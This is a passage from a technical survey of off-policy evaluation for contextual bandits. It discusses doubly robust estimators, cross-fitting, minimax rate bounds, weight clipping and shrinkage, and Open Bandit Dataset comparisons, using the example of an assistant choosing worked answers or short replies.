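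Satisfying the condition does not guarantee that the bias is small in a real log. With rates of 0.35 and 0.20, a hundred times as much data reduces the scaled bound only from 0.63 to 0.50, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10^20 records. If no true or fitted propensity is below ε, an error in the propensities can become up to 1/ε² times as large in the weights, or 400 times as large when ε = 0.05. This constant factor does not change the rate, but it can make the remainder large at any realistic sample size.

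Whether a model can achieve the required rate depends on how complicated the true function is. For smooth functions, *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition s > d/2, where d is the number of continuous variables in the context and s is roughly the number of bounded derivatives that both nuisance functions have. The best estimators' error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)), and this exponent is greater than 1/4 in magnitude exactly when s > d/2. A context with ten variables therefore requires more than five derivatives, which is a strong assumption but far weaker than the 70 derivatives in Hirano and colleagues' theorem for weighting alone.

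The two functions can also differ in smoothness. If the propensity has smoothness s₁ and the reward function s₂, the exponents add up to more than 1/2 when s₁·s₂ > d²/4. With ten variables, smoothness of 10 for one function and 3 for the other is enough, because 30 exceeds 25.

Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for sparse functions, which depend on only a few of many available features. If k₁ features affect the propensity and k₂ affect the reward, methods such as the lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero) have errors of about √(k₁/n) and √(k₂/n), ignoring logarithms. The product-rate condition then requires k₁·k₂ to be much smaller than n. Without sample splitting, k₁² + k₂² must be much smaller than n instead. For a log of 10,000 records with 5 features affecting the propensity and 200 affecting the reward, the product is 1,000, a tenth of n, but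 the sum of squares is about 40,000, four times n.

A rate describes how quickly errors shrink as the log grows, so an analyst can't verify it from one log. Good held-out predictions are encouraging, but they don't show whether the product of the two models' errors is small compared with the standard error. Qiu points to tests by Liu and colleagues that assess the bias from this product for a given dataset and pair of fitted models. Bonvini and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the nuisance functions, no estimator can improve on the product rate in the worst case. The next section discusses this result.

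### When one model converges to the wrong function

Double robustness still makes the estimate consistent, meaning that it converges to V, if just one of the two models converges to the truth. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves this for a contextual-bandit estimator that fits both models to the log. But the interval around a consistent estimate can have the wrong coverage. If one model's error stays constant, the product-rate condition requires the other model's error to shrink faster than 1/√n. Even a correctly specified model with a fixed number of coefficients does not normally achieve that rate.

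Suppose the assistant's log records a propensity of 0.2 for hard requests instead of 0.1, and the analyst fits separate success rates for easy and hard requests. The estimate converges to 0.70, but the interval is too narrow. Each outcome of a worked answer to a hard request enters the scores with a weight of 5. It also affects the estimate through the fitted success rate, with another effective weight of 5. The total weight is 10, so the true variance is 1.37, but the scores include only the first 5 and give a variance of 0.47. As a result, the nominal 95% interval covers V about 75% of the time, and more data does not improve the coverage.

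The table shows the coverage in large logs for several combinations. "Observed frequencies" are propensities estimated separately for easy and hard requests.

| Propensities | Reward model | Variance from the scores | True variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | Separate rates | 1.37 | 1.37 | 95% |
| Observed frequencies | Ignores context | 1.50 | 1.37 | 96% |
| Hard requests recorded as 0.2 | Separate rates | 0.47 | 1.37 | 75% |
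| Hard requests recorded as 0.05 | Separate rates | 4.97 | 1.37 | Over 99.9% |

In the second row, the propensities are right and the reward model is wrong. The interval is slightly too wide because the scores do not reflect the precision gained by estimating the propensities. In simulations, *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) found that uncorrected intervals covered the truth too often or too rarely, depending on which model was wrong. *Doubly Robust Inference for Targeted Minimum Loss Based Estimation in Randomized Trials* (2017) predicts incorrect coverage for the ordinary DR interval in one such scenario and conservative coverage in another. Both papers offer corrected intervals.

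Coverage can be much worse if the correct model is flexible and converges slowly. Suppose the propensity for hard requests is again wrongly recorded as 0.2, and the reward model's predictions for them are too high by 0.167 when the log has 1,000 records. Suppose also that this error halves with every tenfold increase in the log, a rate of about n^(−0.3). The bias of the DR estimate is a quarter of the reward model's error, so it halves too, but the standard error falls by a factor of 3.2. The estimate therefore gets closer to 0.70 as the log grows, but its 95% interval covers V less often. If we treat the reward model's error as purely systematic, coverage is about 54% at 1,000 records, 14% at 10,000 and less than 1% at 100,000.

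If the reward model still does not use context, the estimate converges to 0.742, as calculated earlier. At 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.022 and the bias is 0.042, so the interval again covers V about 54% of the time. At 10,000 requests, the interval almost never covers V.

### Choosing the number of folds

With more folds, each model trains on more of the log: 50% with two folds, 80% with five and 90% with ten. But the training sets overlap more, and fitting takes more computation. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in various examples and simulations.

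Velez derived how the bias depends on K, the number of folds. If the error of the nuisance estimates shrinks like n^(−φ), the leading part of the bias is proportional to (1 + 1/(K − 1))^(2φ). With φ = 0.3, this bias is 52% larger with two folds than when leaving out one record at a time, 14% larger with five folds and 7% larger with ten. Velez therefore recommends ten folds over five. The result covers methods such as local polynomial regression, which fits a simple curve around each point. Letting the number of folds grow as fast as the number of records requires a further stability condition, and Velez does not know whether deep neural networks satisfy it. When the log contains correct propensities, cross-fitted DR is unbiased for any number of folds, so the choice affects only its precision.

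In simulations, the effect of the number of folds varies more than this formula suggests. *Causal machine learning methods and use of cross-fitting* (2024) found that the number mostly made little difference. Five or more folds gave slightly less variable estimates in small samples, but two folds gave less bias in one complex scenario with 2,000 records. In *Causal Inference in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models with Binary Outcomes* (2025), with 500 records and 800 predictors, more folds made double machine learning more accurate and more stable. It remained somewhat unstable in one design even with four or five folds, and the paper's own method, which does not split the data, consistently did better.

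Records are assigned to folds at random, so two analysts running the same code on the same log can get slightly different estimates. Repeating the split and combining the results reduces this variation. *Three Routes to One Answer* also examined double cross-fitting, which fits the propensity and reward models on separate training folds. In data on weight gain after quitting smoking, double cross-fitting with 100 repetitions gave estimates of 3.36 and 3.37 kg, within the same 0.07 kg range as the other methods. Estimates from single splits varied more with double cross-fitting than with ordinary cross-fitting, as one might expect when each model trains on less data.

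### Tuning the models

Cross-fitting prevents a model from scoring its own training records, but it does not make a poor model accurate. The size of the remainder depends on the choice of method and its settings, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a penalty. *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning* (Bach, Schacht and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,600 simulated datasets from a 2019 competition, each with 1,000 or 2,000 records and 200 covariates. The paper compared the lasso, random forests, boosted trees and an automated system that searches over several methods.

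They also compared three ways of tuning: choosing the settings on the full sample and then cross-fitting, choosing them again within each set of training folds, and reserving half of the data for tuning alone. The first two performed about equally well for most methods. Reserving half of the data gave less accurate and more variable estimates, although the disadvantage faded in larger samples. Tuning on the full sample lets held-out records influence the settings, but in these experiments that did less harm than reserving half of the data. Tuning within the training folds avoids this influence but takes K times as much computation.

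Default settings sometimes caused substantial bias. In one of Bach and colleagues' illustrations, the nuisance models were regression stumps (trees with a single split), which were too simple for the data. The estimates were severely biased despite cross-fitting and an orthogonal score, while the distribution of estimates from a tuned random forest was close to the expected normal. Even with tuning, average coverage across the competition datasets was below 95%, mainly because no single method suited every data-generating process.

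Bach and colleagues recommend choosing the method with the lowest combined held-out error across both nuisance models, in line with the product-rate condition. This gave the best average accuracy of the strategies they tried. It did not always pick the method with the least bias, especially in small samples with noisy outcomes, where most of the prediction error is noise that no model could remove. In *Causal machine learning methods and use of cross-fitting*, a larger collection of candidate methods substantially reduced bias in some complex scenarios, but elsewhere a smaller collection did as well or better.

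## Limits on improving the product rate

When the analyst has to estimate the propensities, the bias of the cross-fitted DR estimator can be as large as the product of the errors in the weights and the reward model. Whether another estimator could work with less accurate models depends on what the analyst knows. If the log contains the propensities, DR's error already shrinks like 1/√n, even if the reward model has no predictive value. If the analyst has only two fitted models and bounds on their errors, no estimator can improve on the product rate. Smoothness of the nuisance functions can allow a faster rate, as can knowing which functions the learning algorithm searched.

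### Known propensities and rewards that no model can learn

The section on efficiency introduced Wang and colleagues' lower bound for logs whose contexts practically never repeat. For given policies and contexts, no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below this bound for all possible rewards. Up to a constant factor, the bound equals (E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²])/n, where R is the largest possible mean reward. IPS matches it, and so does DR if its predictions stay between 0 and R.

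The efficiency bound, E[w²σ²] + Var(v(x)), has no term in R² and can be much smaller. To see how both results can be true, suppose that every request to the assistant has unique text, which fully determines whether a worked answer would succeed. Worked answers would succeed on 80% of the easy texts and 60% of the hard ones, with no other pattern to the successes. The reward then has no noise, so the efficiency bound is just the variance of v(x), 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which is as precise as a live trial.

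But because no text recurs, the log looks exactly like one from the original assistant, whose answers succeeded at random with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60. No estimator can do better than 1.37 for that assistant across a small range of success rates, so the same limit must apply here. Wang and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof, where they set each mean reward to either R(x,a) or zero at random.

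The efficiency bound applies to a fixed reward function as the log grows, so a flexible model can eventually learn even an intricate function. Wang and colleagues instead fix the length of the log and consider the worst reward function for that length, which can be too intricate to learn from the log.

The term in R² counts only combinations of context and action that are too rare to recur. If difficulty were the only context, each combination would appear hundreds of times in a log of 10,000 requests, so the term would vanish and observed success rates would be enough to learn the reward function. IPS with the true propensities would then be wasteful, as it was in the original assistant example.

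DR is more precise than IPS on a particular log if its reward model is moderately good, even where the two have the same worst-case rate. Wang and colleagues also propose an estimator called SWITCH, which accepts some bias where the weights are large (see the next section).

### When only the size of the errors is known

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) studies an analyst who receives a fresh sample and two already fitted models, one of the weights and one of the reward. The analyst knows that the L2 error is at most ε for the weights and at most δ for the reward model, but not whether the true functions are smooth, sparse or otherwise simple. An estimator is "structure-agnostic" if its guarantee depends only on such error bounds, as DR's does.

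Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than about n^(−1/2) + εδ. Their theorem covers three quantities. The closest to a policy value is the average covariance between treatment and outcome among people with the same covariates. Bonvini and colleagues proved the same bound for the mean outcome if everyone received the same treatment, which is the value of a policy that always takes one action. Their proof requires ε to be no larger than δ, and they credit the other case to Jin and Syrgkanis (2024).

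The argument compares two cases, uniform and mixed, that produce the same log but have different policy values. Suppose that for every request, the fitted models predict a propensity of 0.5 for a worked answer and a success rate of 0.70. In the uniform case, these predictions are exactly right. In the mixed case, there are two kinds of requests, A and B.

| Requests | Share | Propensity of a worked answer | Worked answers that succeed |
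|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform case, all requests | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Mixed case, kind A | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| Mixed case, kind B | 50% | 40% | 58% |

In both cases, half of the requests receive worked answers and 70% of those answers succeed. But the value of always sending a worked answer is 0.70 in the uniform case and (0.78 + 0.58)/2 = 0.68 in the mixed case. If no text recurs and the kind of request cannot be predicted from similar texts, the analyst cannot tell the two cases apart. Reporting 0.70 would be wrong by 0.02 in the mixed case. The safest choice is 0.69, which is wrong by 0.01 in either case.

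In the mixed case, the L2 error is 0.289 for the weights and 0.069 for the reward model. Their product, 0.020, equals the difference between the policy's true values in the two cases. DR gives 0.70 in both cases, so its worst-case error is only twice the smallest possible. At 10,000 requests, its standard error is about 0.0065, and in the mixed case its 95% interval covers the true value only about 13% of the time.

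The general proofs treat the hidden pattern as random and average over the possible patterns. One way to build such a pattern is to divide the contexts into far more than n² cells and toss a coin for each. Two logged requests then almost never share a cell, so even the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test between two hypotheses, can barely tell them apart.

Recording the propensities would resolve the ambiguity. Every request of kind A would have a logged propensity of 0.6 and every request of kind B a logged propensity of 0.4, so IPS would converge to the correct value of 0.68.

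The previous section showed that DR's interval can fail when one model converges to the wrong function. The bound implies that if the other model converges more slowly than 1/√n, as flexible models usually do, no estimator can guarantee a valid interval that shrinks like 1/√n without further assumptions. Bonvini and colleagues add that this is no reason to avoid such assumptions in practice.

### Estimating the bias under smoothness

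DR's remainder is the average product of two errors, which an analyst could estimate and subtract. Robins and colleagues developed this idea from 2008 onwards as the theory of higher-order influence functions. The ordinary influence function adjusts the estimate with an average over single records. The second-order correction averages over pairs, and higher orders use larger groups.

In the mixed case, each worked answer has a fitted weight of 2. Subtracting 1 from this weight gives +1 for each worked answer, and each short reply gets −1. These numbers would average zero within each kind if the propensities were right, but they average +0.2 for kind A and −0.2 for kind B. The residuals of the worked answers average +0.08 for kind A and −0.12 for kind B. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.016 for kind A and 0.024 for kind B, with a mean of 0.020. Subtracting this mean from the DR estimate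 of 0.70 gives 0.68.

The analyst cannot see which kind each request is, so the method pairs requests with similar contexts, taking the weight term from one and the residual from the other. This works if similar requests tend to be of the same kind. If they are no more likely to be of the same kind than any other two requests, the correction averages zero and only adds noise.

When the two nuisance functions are smooth, data from one context are informative about similar contexts. Bonvini and colleagues give the best possible rate as n^(−1/2) + n^(−4s/(4s+d)), where d is the number of continuous variables in the context and s is the average number of bounded derivatives of the two functions. An error of order 1/√n is therefore possible when s is at least d/4, whereas the product rate requires s to be more than d/2 if both functions are equally smooth. With ten variables, the requirement falls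 from more than five derivatives to two and a half. If both functions have only two derivatives, the product of the errors shrinks like n^(−0.29), while the best possible rate is n^(−0.44).

This rate does not contradict the product bound, because the proof of that bound relies on patterns too jagged to count as smooth. A smooth function can cause much less undetected bias than an arbitrary function at the same distance from the fitted model.

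Few analysts use these estimators. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilized Higher-Order Influence Functions*, explain that the original versions required estimating the density of the contexts, which is difficult with more than a few variables. A later version avoids this by describing each context with k basis functions, such as polynomials, and inverting a k × k matrix estimated from a separate sample. The inversion becomes numerically unstable when k is large relative to n.

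Liu and colleagues estimate the matrix from the same records they use for the correction. In earlier simulations this was more stable, but nobody had proved it valid. They prove root-n normality when k grows more slowly than n, without assuming that the density of the contexts is smooth. One of their examples is the mean outcome under a single treatment, with both the inverse propensity and the reward function written as combinations of the basis functions. The theorem does not cover the error from approximating the functions this way, so the analyst still needs a basis that describes both well.

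### Valid intervals when one model is wrong

Bonvini and colleagues also propose a compromise between assuming nothing about the functions and assuming that they are smooth in all the context variables. They keep the error bounds ε and δ but also assume that each model's average error varies smoothly with a few summaries of the context. For the reward model, these summaries are its prediction, the true weight and the fitted weight, so the assumption requires smoothness in three variables instead of perhaps hundreds.

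The lower bound then falls to n^(−1/2) + min(ε², δ²), and Bonvini and colleagues construct an estimator that reaches it under certain conditions. Only one of the two errors has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and the other model can converge to the wrong function. For example, suppose the weights' error shrinks like n^(−0.30) and the reward model's like n^(−0.15). Their product shrinks like n^(−0.45), too slowly to meet the product-rate condition, but the squared error of the weights shrinks like n^(−0.60), which is faster than n^(−1/2).

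A simpler version of the estimator pairs records with similar fitted weights instead of similar contexts. Suppose the assistant's log wrongly records a propensity of 0.2 for hard requests and the reward model ignores context, so that DR converges to 0.742. Among hard requests, a tenth receive worked answers with a fitted weight of 5, so the weight term averages 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. The residuals average −0.167. The product of these averages is 0.083. Hard requests are half of the traffic, so the correction is 0.042, and subtracting it from 0.742 gives 0.70.

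Both models are wrong in this example, but the fitted weights still separate easy requests from hard ones. In the earlier mixed case, every worked answer has the same fitted weight, and this correction would average zero. In general, pairing by fitted weight can mix requests with different true weights. If the reward model's error varies smoothly with the weights, the mismatch is of order ε. The remaining bias is this mismatch times the error of the weights, so it is of order ε².

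It is hard to know whether the smoothness assumption holds for a particular pair of fitted models. Bonvini and colleagues justify it only in idealised cases, such as when errors and weights follow a joint normal distribution, and leave a formal study of specific learning methods to later work. *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, one of the papers with corrected intervals mentioned in the previous section, uses a similar condition. It relies on isotonic calibration, which passes a model's predictions through a non-decreasing step function fitted to the data.

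### Separating approximation error from stochastic error

A learning algorithm searches a class of functions, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Its approximation error, a, is the distance from the true function to the nearest function in the class. Its stochastic error, e, comes from choosing a function using only n records. For a linear model with k coefficients, e is about √(k/n). The total error is about a + e, and a larger class usually has a smaller a but a larger e.

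Three papers from 2026 show that these two errors affect the final estimate differently. They start from the partial linear model, in which an action changes the expected reward by the same amount in every context:

reward = b(x) + τt + noise

For the assistant, t is 1 for a worked answer and 0 for a short reply, and b(x) is the success rate of a short reply. The target, τ, is the gain from a worked answer. It equals the difference in value between always sending worked answers and always sending short replies, but only if easy and hard requests benefit equally from worked answers.

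*Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no model can learn the propensities. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (Gu, 2026) allows one class of functions to approximate both nuisance functions. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) solves the case of two different classes by proving a lower bound that matches the error of an estimator by Gu. The table shows the error beyond 1/√n, ignoring constants. The subscript q refers to the reward and p to the propensity.

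| Paper | Double machine learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, June | a_q + e_q | a_q + e_q² |
| Gu, July | (a_q + e)(a_p + e) | a_q a_p + e² |
| Hu and Simchi-Levi, September | (a_q + e_q)(a_p + e_p) | a_q a_p + min(a_p e_q + e_p², a_q e_p + e_q²) |

If a_q is 0.01, e_q is 0.10, and no model can learn the propensities, the bound falls from 0.11 to 0.02. For comparison, 1/√n is 0.01 at 10,000 records.

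Gu and colleagues propose an estimator that has the same form as DR but does not compute the weights from a propensity model. The analyst fits the reward model on half of the log, then chooses a separate weight for each record in the other half, without looking at those records' rewards. The weights must balance the class of reward models. If f is the difference between any two models in the class, the weighted average of f over the logged actions must match its average under the target policy to within about the mean square of f plus e_q².

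If the class contains only models with separate success rates for easy and hard requests, balancing gives the observed-frequency weights from the section on efficiency. With a neural network, the analyst has to search for the difference that the current weights balance worst, adjust the weights, and repeat.

The reward model's error has two parts. The first is the difference between the fitted model and the best model in the class. Both models belong to the class, so the weights balance this difference and reduce its contribution to about its square, which removes the first-order stochastic error. The second part is the difference between the best model and the truth. This difference lies outside the class, so the weights are not guaranteed to balance it, and a_q remains in the rate.

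Gu starts from the double machine learning weights and changes them as little as possible while balancing the class. This keeps the benefit of a good propensity model, so the approximation errors enter as the product a_q a_p instead of as a_q alone. When the propensity is easier to learn than the reward, Gu adjusts the reward predictions instead. The analyst must decide which function is easier to learn, and the best adjustment size depends on the unknown errors.

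These rates are compatible with the earlier lower bounds because they assume the analyst has different information. Balakrishnan and colleagues take the fitted models as given, and the truth can differ from them in any direction. In the 2026 papers, the analyst knows the class the algorithm searched and can choose both the class and the fitting procedure. The stochastic error then points in known directions, which the weights can balance. Gu and colleagues note that the earlier framework is close to theirs with the stochastic error set to zero. Hu and Simchi-Levi cite work by Jin and colleagues showing that, when the analyst has only the fitted models, the usual first-order correction has the best possible rate for a two-action partially linear model.

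Hu and Simchi-Levi prove their lower bound with four comparisons like the one between the uniform and mixed cases. They hide a pattern outside both classes in the first comparison, outside only the reward class in the second, outside only the propensity class in the third, and inside both in the fourth. A pattern outside both classes produces the term a_q a_p, which no choice of weights can remove.

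The matching lower bounds in all three papers apply only to the partial linear model, but some of their estimators work beyond it. Gu and colleagues extend their upper bound to averages that depend linearly on the reward function, such as the average treatment effect. A policy value is such an average and meets their continuity condition if the importance weights are bounded. Gu extends the method for an easier reward function to linear quantities in general, and the method for an easier propensity to average treatment effects. These estimators can therefore improve on the product rate for policy values, but the papers do not establish the best possible rate.

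### Choosing how flexible the reward model should be

Double machine learning depends on the total error of each model, so it is natural to tune each for accurate prediction. An estimator with balanced weights needs a more flexible reward model when the propensities are hard to learn. The reward model's stochastic error affects the estimate mainly through its square, so it is reasonable to undersmooth, which means accepting some extra noise in exchange for a smaller approximation error.

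Suppose the propensity learner has an approximation error of 0.30 and a stochastic error of 0.10. The table shows the results of Hu and Simchi-Levi's formulas for two reward learners, with all constants set to 1.

| Reward learner | a_q | e_q | Total error | Product bound | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for prediction | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| More flexible | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.014 |

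The more flexible reward learner predicts less accurately and worsens the product bound, but it lowers the best possible error. These results therefore don't justify undersmoothing with ordinary DR. The choice of reward learner also depends on the propensity learner. If the propensity learner's errors were both only 0.05, the more flexible reward learner would raise the best possible error from about 0.006 to 0.0075.

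Gu and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with a neural network and 1,024 records in each half of the data. The network predicted the outcome function best after about 40 passes through the training data, but the estimate of τ was most accurate after about 100, when the network was already overfitting. As they made the propensity side harder to learn, the error of double machine learning grew, while that of their estimator hardly changed.

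In a real log, the analyst cannot observe a and e separately. Held-out prediction error combines both with the noise in the rewards, and minimizing it would lead the analyst to stop at 40 passes. Once the analyst has chosen a class, they can use Gu and colleagues' estimator without knowing the two errors, but they need both to find the best class. If the log contains correct propensities, the analyst can avoid this problem by using them in DR and choose the reward model only to reduce variance.

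## Weak overlap between the two policies

If the logging policy rarely took the actions that the target policy would take, a few records with large weights can dominate both the doubly robust (DR) estimate and its standard error. If it never took them, the log contains no information about their rewards. An analyst can look for both problems before estimating anything, and most of the remedies accept some bias in return for less noise. (Weights become more extreme still when actions are whole texts or when weights multiply over several steps, which later sections cover.)

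### Checking overlap before estimating

Four quantities are useful: the mean weight, the largest weight, the effective sample size, and the share of the target policy's actions that the logging policy never takes. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

In the assistant's log of 10,000 requests, about 2,500 worked answers have a weight of 2 and about 500 have a weight of 10. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 60,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/60,000, or 1,667. This approximates how many live requests would give an estimate as precise as self-normalised IPS. The correct number is 1,480, because the formula leaves out the rewards, which are noisier on the hard requests that have the large weights.

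The share of actions never taken is the target policy's probability of choosing an action with zero propensity, averaged over the logged contexts. The table shows all four quantities for versions of the assistant that differ only in how often they send worked answers to hard requests.

| Propensity for hard requests | Mean weight | Largest weight in the log | Effective sample size | Share never taken |
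|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 10 | 1,667 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 100 | 196 | 0 |
| 0.02%, one such answer in the log | 1.0 | 5,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.02%, no such answer in the log | 0.5 | 2 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 2 | 2,500 | 50% |

The effective sample size can be misleading on its own. It is highest in the last two rows, where the log contains no worked answers to hard requests. The problem shows up in the mean weight, whose expected value is 1 minus the share of the new policy's actions that the logging policy never takes. With a propensity of 0.02%, the expected value is still 1, and the mean weight falls to 0.5 only because the rare answers happen to be missing from the log.

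A more reliable check is to examine the weights of all the actions the target policy might take, not just the logged ones. In the fourth row, this would show a possible weight of 5,000 for half of the requests. Wang and colleagues consider every action in each logged context when they set candidate limits on the weights. Many systems record only the propensity of the chosen action, so engineers may have to rerun the logging policy on the logged contexts to get the other propensities.

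### How large weights mislead

With a propensity of 0.02%, a log of 10,000 requests contains on average one worked answer to a hard request. About 55% of such logs contain no successful worked answer to a hard request, and the IPS estimate is then about 0.40, with a reported standard error of 0.008. The true value is 0.70 and the true standard error is 0.39. One success raises the estimate to 0.90 and the reported standard error to 0.5, and two successes raise the estimate to 1.40. Because the same few records determine both the estimate and its reported standard error, the reported standard error is smallest when those records are missing.

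The doubly robust (DR) estimator has the same weakness. If the log has no worked answers to hard requests, the reward model may apply the 80% success rate from easy requests to hard ones. The DR estimate is then 0.80, with a standard error of 0.004.

In these examples, the usual interval would eventually work in a much larger log. It may never work if the variance of the weights is infinite, which can happen even when every propensity is above zero. Suppose the target policy always takes one action, and its propensity is below t for a share √t of requests. It is then below 1% for a tenth of requests and below 0.01% for a hundredth. Since E[w²] is the average of 1/π0, it equals

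∫₀¹ (1/t) · 1/(2√t) dt = ∞

The probability that a record's weight exceeds some large number m is proportional to m^(−3/2), so the largest weight among n records is typically of order n^(2/3). That one record moves the average by about n^(−1/3). The error therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), and a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. If rewards are noisy throughout, the efficiency bound is infinite too, so even a perfect reward model does not restore root-n normality for DR.

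Large weights also make simulation results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that the mean squared errors of IPS and DR could have very wide error bars even after 500 repetitions. To get usable comparisons, they capped each squared error at 1, and this cap favoured IPS and DR.

### Clipping, SWITCH and shrinkage

Several remedies keep the DR formula but replace the weight w with a smaller one, ŵ. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, show that, if the propensities are correct and the reward model comes from separate data, the bias is

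E[(ŵ(x,a) − w(x,a)) · (r − q̂(x,a))]

The bias is small if the analyst changes few weights or if the reward model is accurate where the weights change. Setting every weight to zero gives the direct method.

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit λ with λ. The SWITCH estimator uses the reward model alone for actions whose weights exceed a threshold τ, and IPS or DR for the rest. The DR version is equivalent to DR with the large weights set to zero.

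Su and colleagues derive their weights from bounds on the mean squared error. When the bound uses the reward model's prediction error, the problem reduces to minimising

λ(ŵ − w)² + w²ŵ²

for each context and action. The first term penalises bias and the second penalises variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ = λw/(w² + λ)

Su and colleagues call this optimistic shrinkage. If they assume only that predictions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same approach leads to clipping, which analysts had used as a rule of thumb. The table compares the resulting weights.

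| Original weight | Clipped at 20 | SWITCH with DR, threshold 20 | Optimistic shrinkage, λ = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |

Suppose the assistant sends worked answers to 1% of hard requests, so each of these answers has a weight of 100. A reward model that ignores context then predicts 0.796 for every worked answer, because nearly all of the logged ones went to easy requests. The next table shows the root mean squared error for two log sizes, with this model held fixed.

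| Estimator | Bias | Error at 1,000 requests | Error at 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | +0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| SWITCH with DR, threshold 20 | +0.098 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| DR, weights clipped at 20 | +0.078 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| DR | 0 | 0.119 | 0.038 |
| IPS | 0 | 0.174 | 0.055 |

Clipping gives the lowest error at 1,000 requests but twice the error of DR at 10,000. The bias from a fixed limit doesn't shrink as the log grows, so the limit should rise with the size of the log. Clipping biases plain IPS more because IPS has no reward model. With the same limit of 20, the IPS estimate would converge to 0.46, a bias of −0.24.

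Su and colleagues tested their estimators in 108 conditions, combining nine classification datasets, six logging policies, and rewards with or without added noise. With the best λ chosen in hindsight and no reward model, optimistic shrinkage was significantly more accurate than clipping in 51 conditions and less accurate in 21. With an ordinary least-squares reward model, clipping was more accurate in 58 and less accurate in 28.

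Shrinking the weights also changed the best way to fit the reward model, which was now to weight the training records by w². Farajtabar and colleagues' method, which fits the model to minimise the variance of ordinary DR, did poorly. This is plausible because such a model can make biased predictions that only the full weights can correct.

### Choosing an estimator from the log

With a real log, the analyst doesn't know which limit or estimator has the lowest error. The analyst usually estimates each candidate's variance, adds an estimate or upper bound of its squared bias, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total. Variance is relatively easy to estimate once the large weights are gone, but bias is not.

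Wang and colleagues tune SWITCH by assuming the worst possible reward-model error for every action above the threshold. In the assistant example with a propensity of 1%, the target policy takes those actions half the time, so the bias bound is 0.5, while the true bias is 0.098. This rule would therefore select ordinary DR for any log with more than about 56 requests, although switching would reduce the error in logs of up to about 1,450. The caution ensures that the tuned estimator has the same worst-case rate as IPS.

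In Wang and colleagues' experiments on ten classification datasets, the tuned version of SWITCH with DR beat the other practical methods overall and did nearly as well as it would have with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. MAGIC, which Thomas and Brunskill introduced in 2016, combines estimates from several thresholds. It tended to revert to the direct method because it underestimated that method's bias.

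Estimating the clipped estimator's bias directly requires the large weights the analyst is trying to avoid. At 1,000 requests, the clipped estimator in the table has a bias of 0.078. The analyst could estimate this bias by subtracting the ordinary DR estimate from the clipped one, but the difference has a standard error of 0.094, which is larger than the bias.

Su and colleagues use the smallest of three bias estimates in their selection rule. They prove that, with valid bias bounds, the chosen estimator's mean squared error exceeds that of the best unbiased candidate by at most a term of order n^(−3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. This limits how much worse than DR the chosen estimator can be, but it doesn't guarantee the best amount of shrinkage. Adding two standard errors to each bias estimate is closer to the theory and gave the best results by a large margin when rewards were deterministic,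 but it performed considerably worse when rewards were noisy. Su and colleagues therefore recommend using the bias estimates without the added standard errors.

### Comparisons on real logs

The Open Bandit Dataset can be used to test off-policy estimates on real decisions because it contains logs from two policies that ran at the same time. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each recommendation either to a policy that chose items uniformly at random or to one that used Thompson sampling, which favours items that have done well while still trying others. An analyst can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

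*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* reports the errors over 200 resamples of 300,000 records. The table gives click rates and root mean squared errors in clicks per 1,000 recommendations. The last column uses optimistic shrinkage with an automatically chosen λ.

| Log and target policy | Items | True rate | Direct method | IPS | DR | DR with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson log, random target | All | 3.5 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
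| | Men's | 5.1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| | Women's | 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Random log, Thompson target | All | 5.0 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | Men's | 6.7 | 1.76 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| | Women's | 6.4 | 0.58 | 1.65 | 1.54 | 1.52 |

Shrinkage helped only with the Thompson log. The random policy gave each of K items a propensity of 1/K, so no weight in its log can exceed K, which was at most 80. Thompson sampling rarely shows items with low estimated rewards, so the weights in its log can be much larger when the target policy chooses at random.

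Automatic tuning also had mixed results here. In a separate test of λ on the all-items data, it matched the best setting for the random log. For the Thompson log, it set λ to 10,000, which gave an error of 0.323, compared with 0.245 for a λ of 1,000. SWITCH had the same errors as ordinary DR in every row, which suggests that, as tuned, it never switched.

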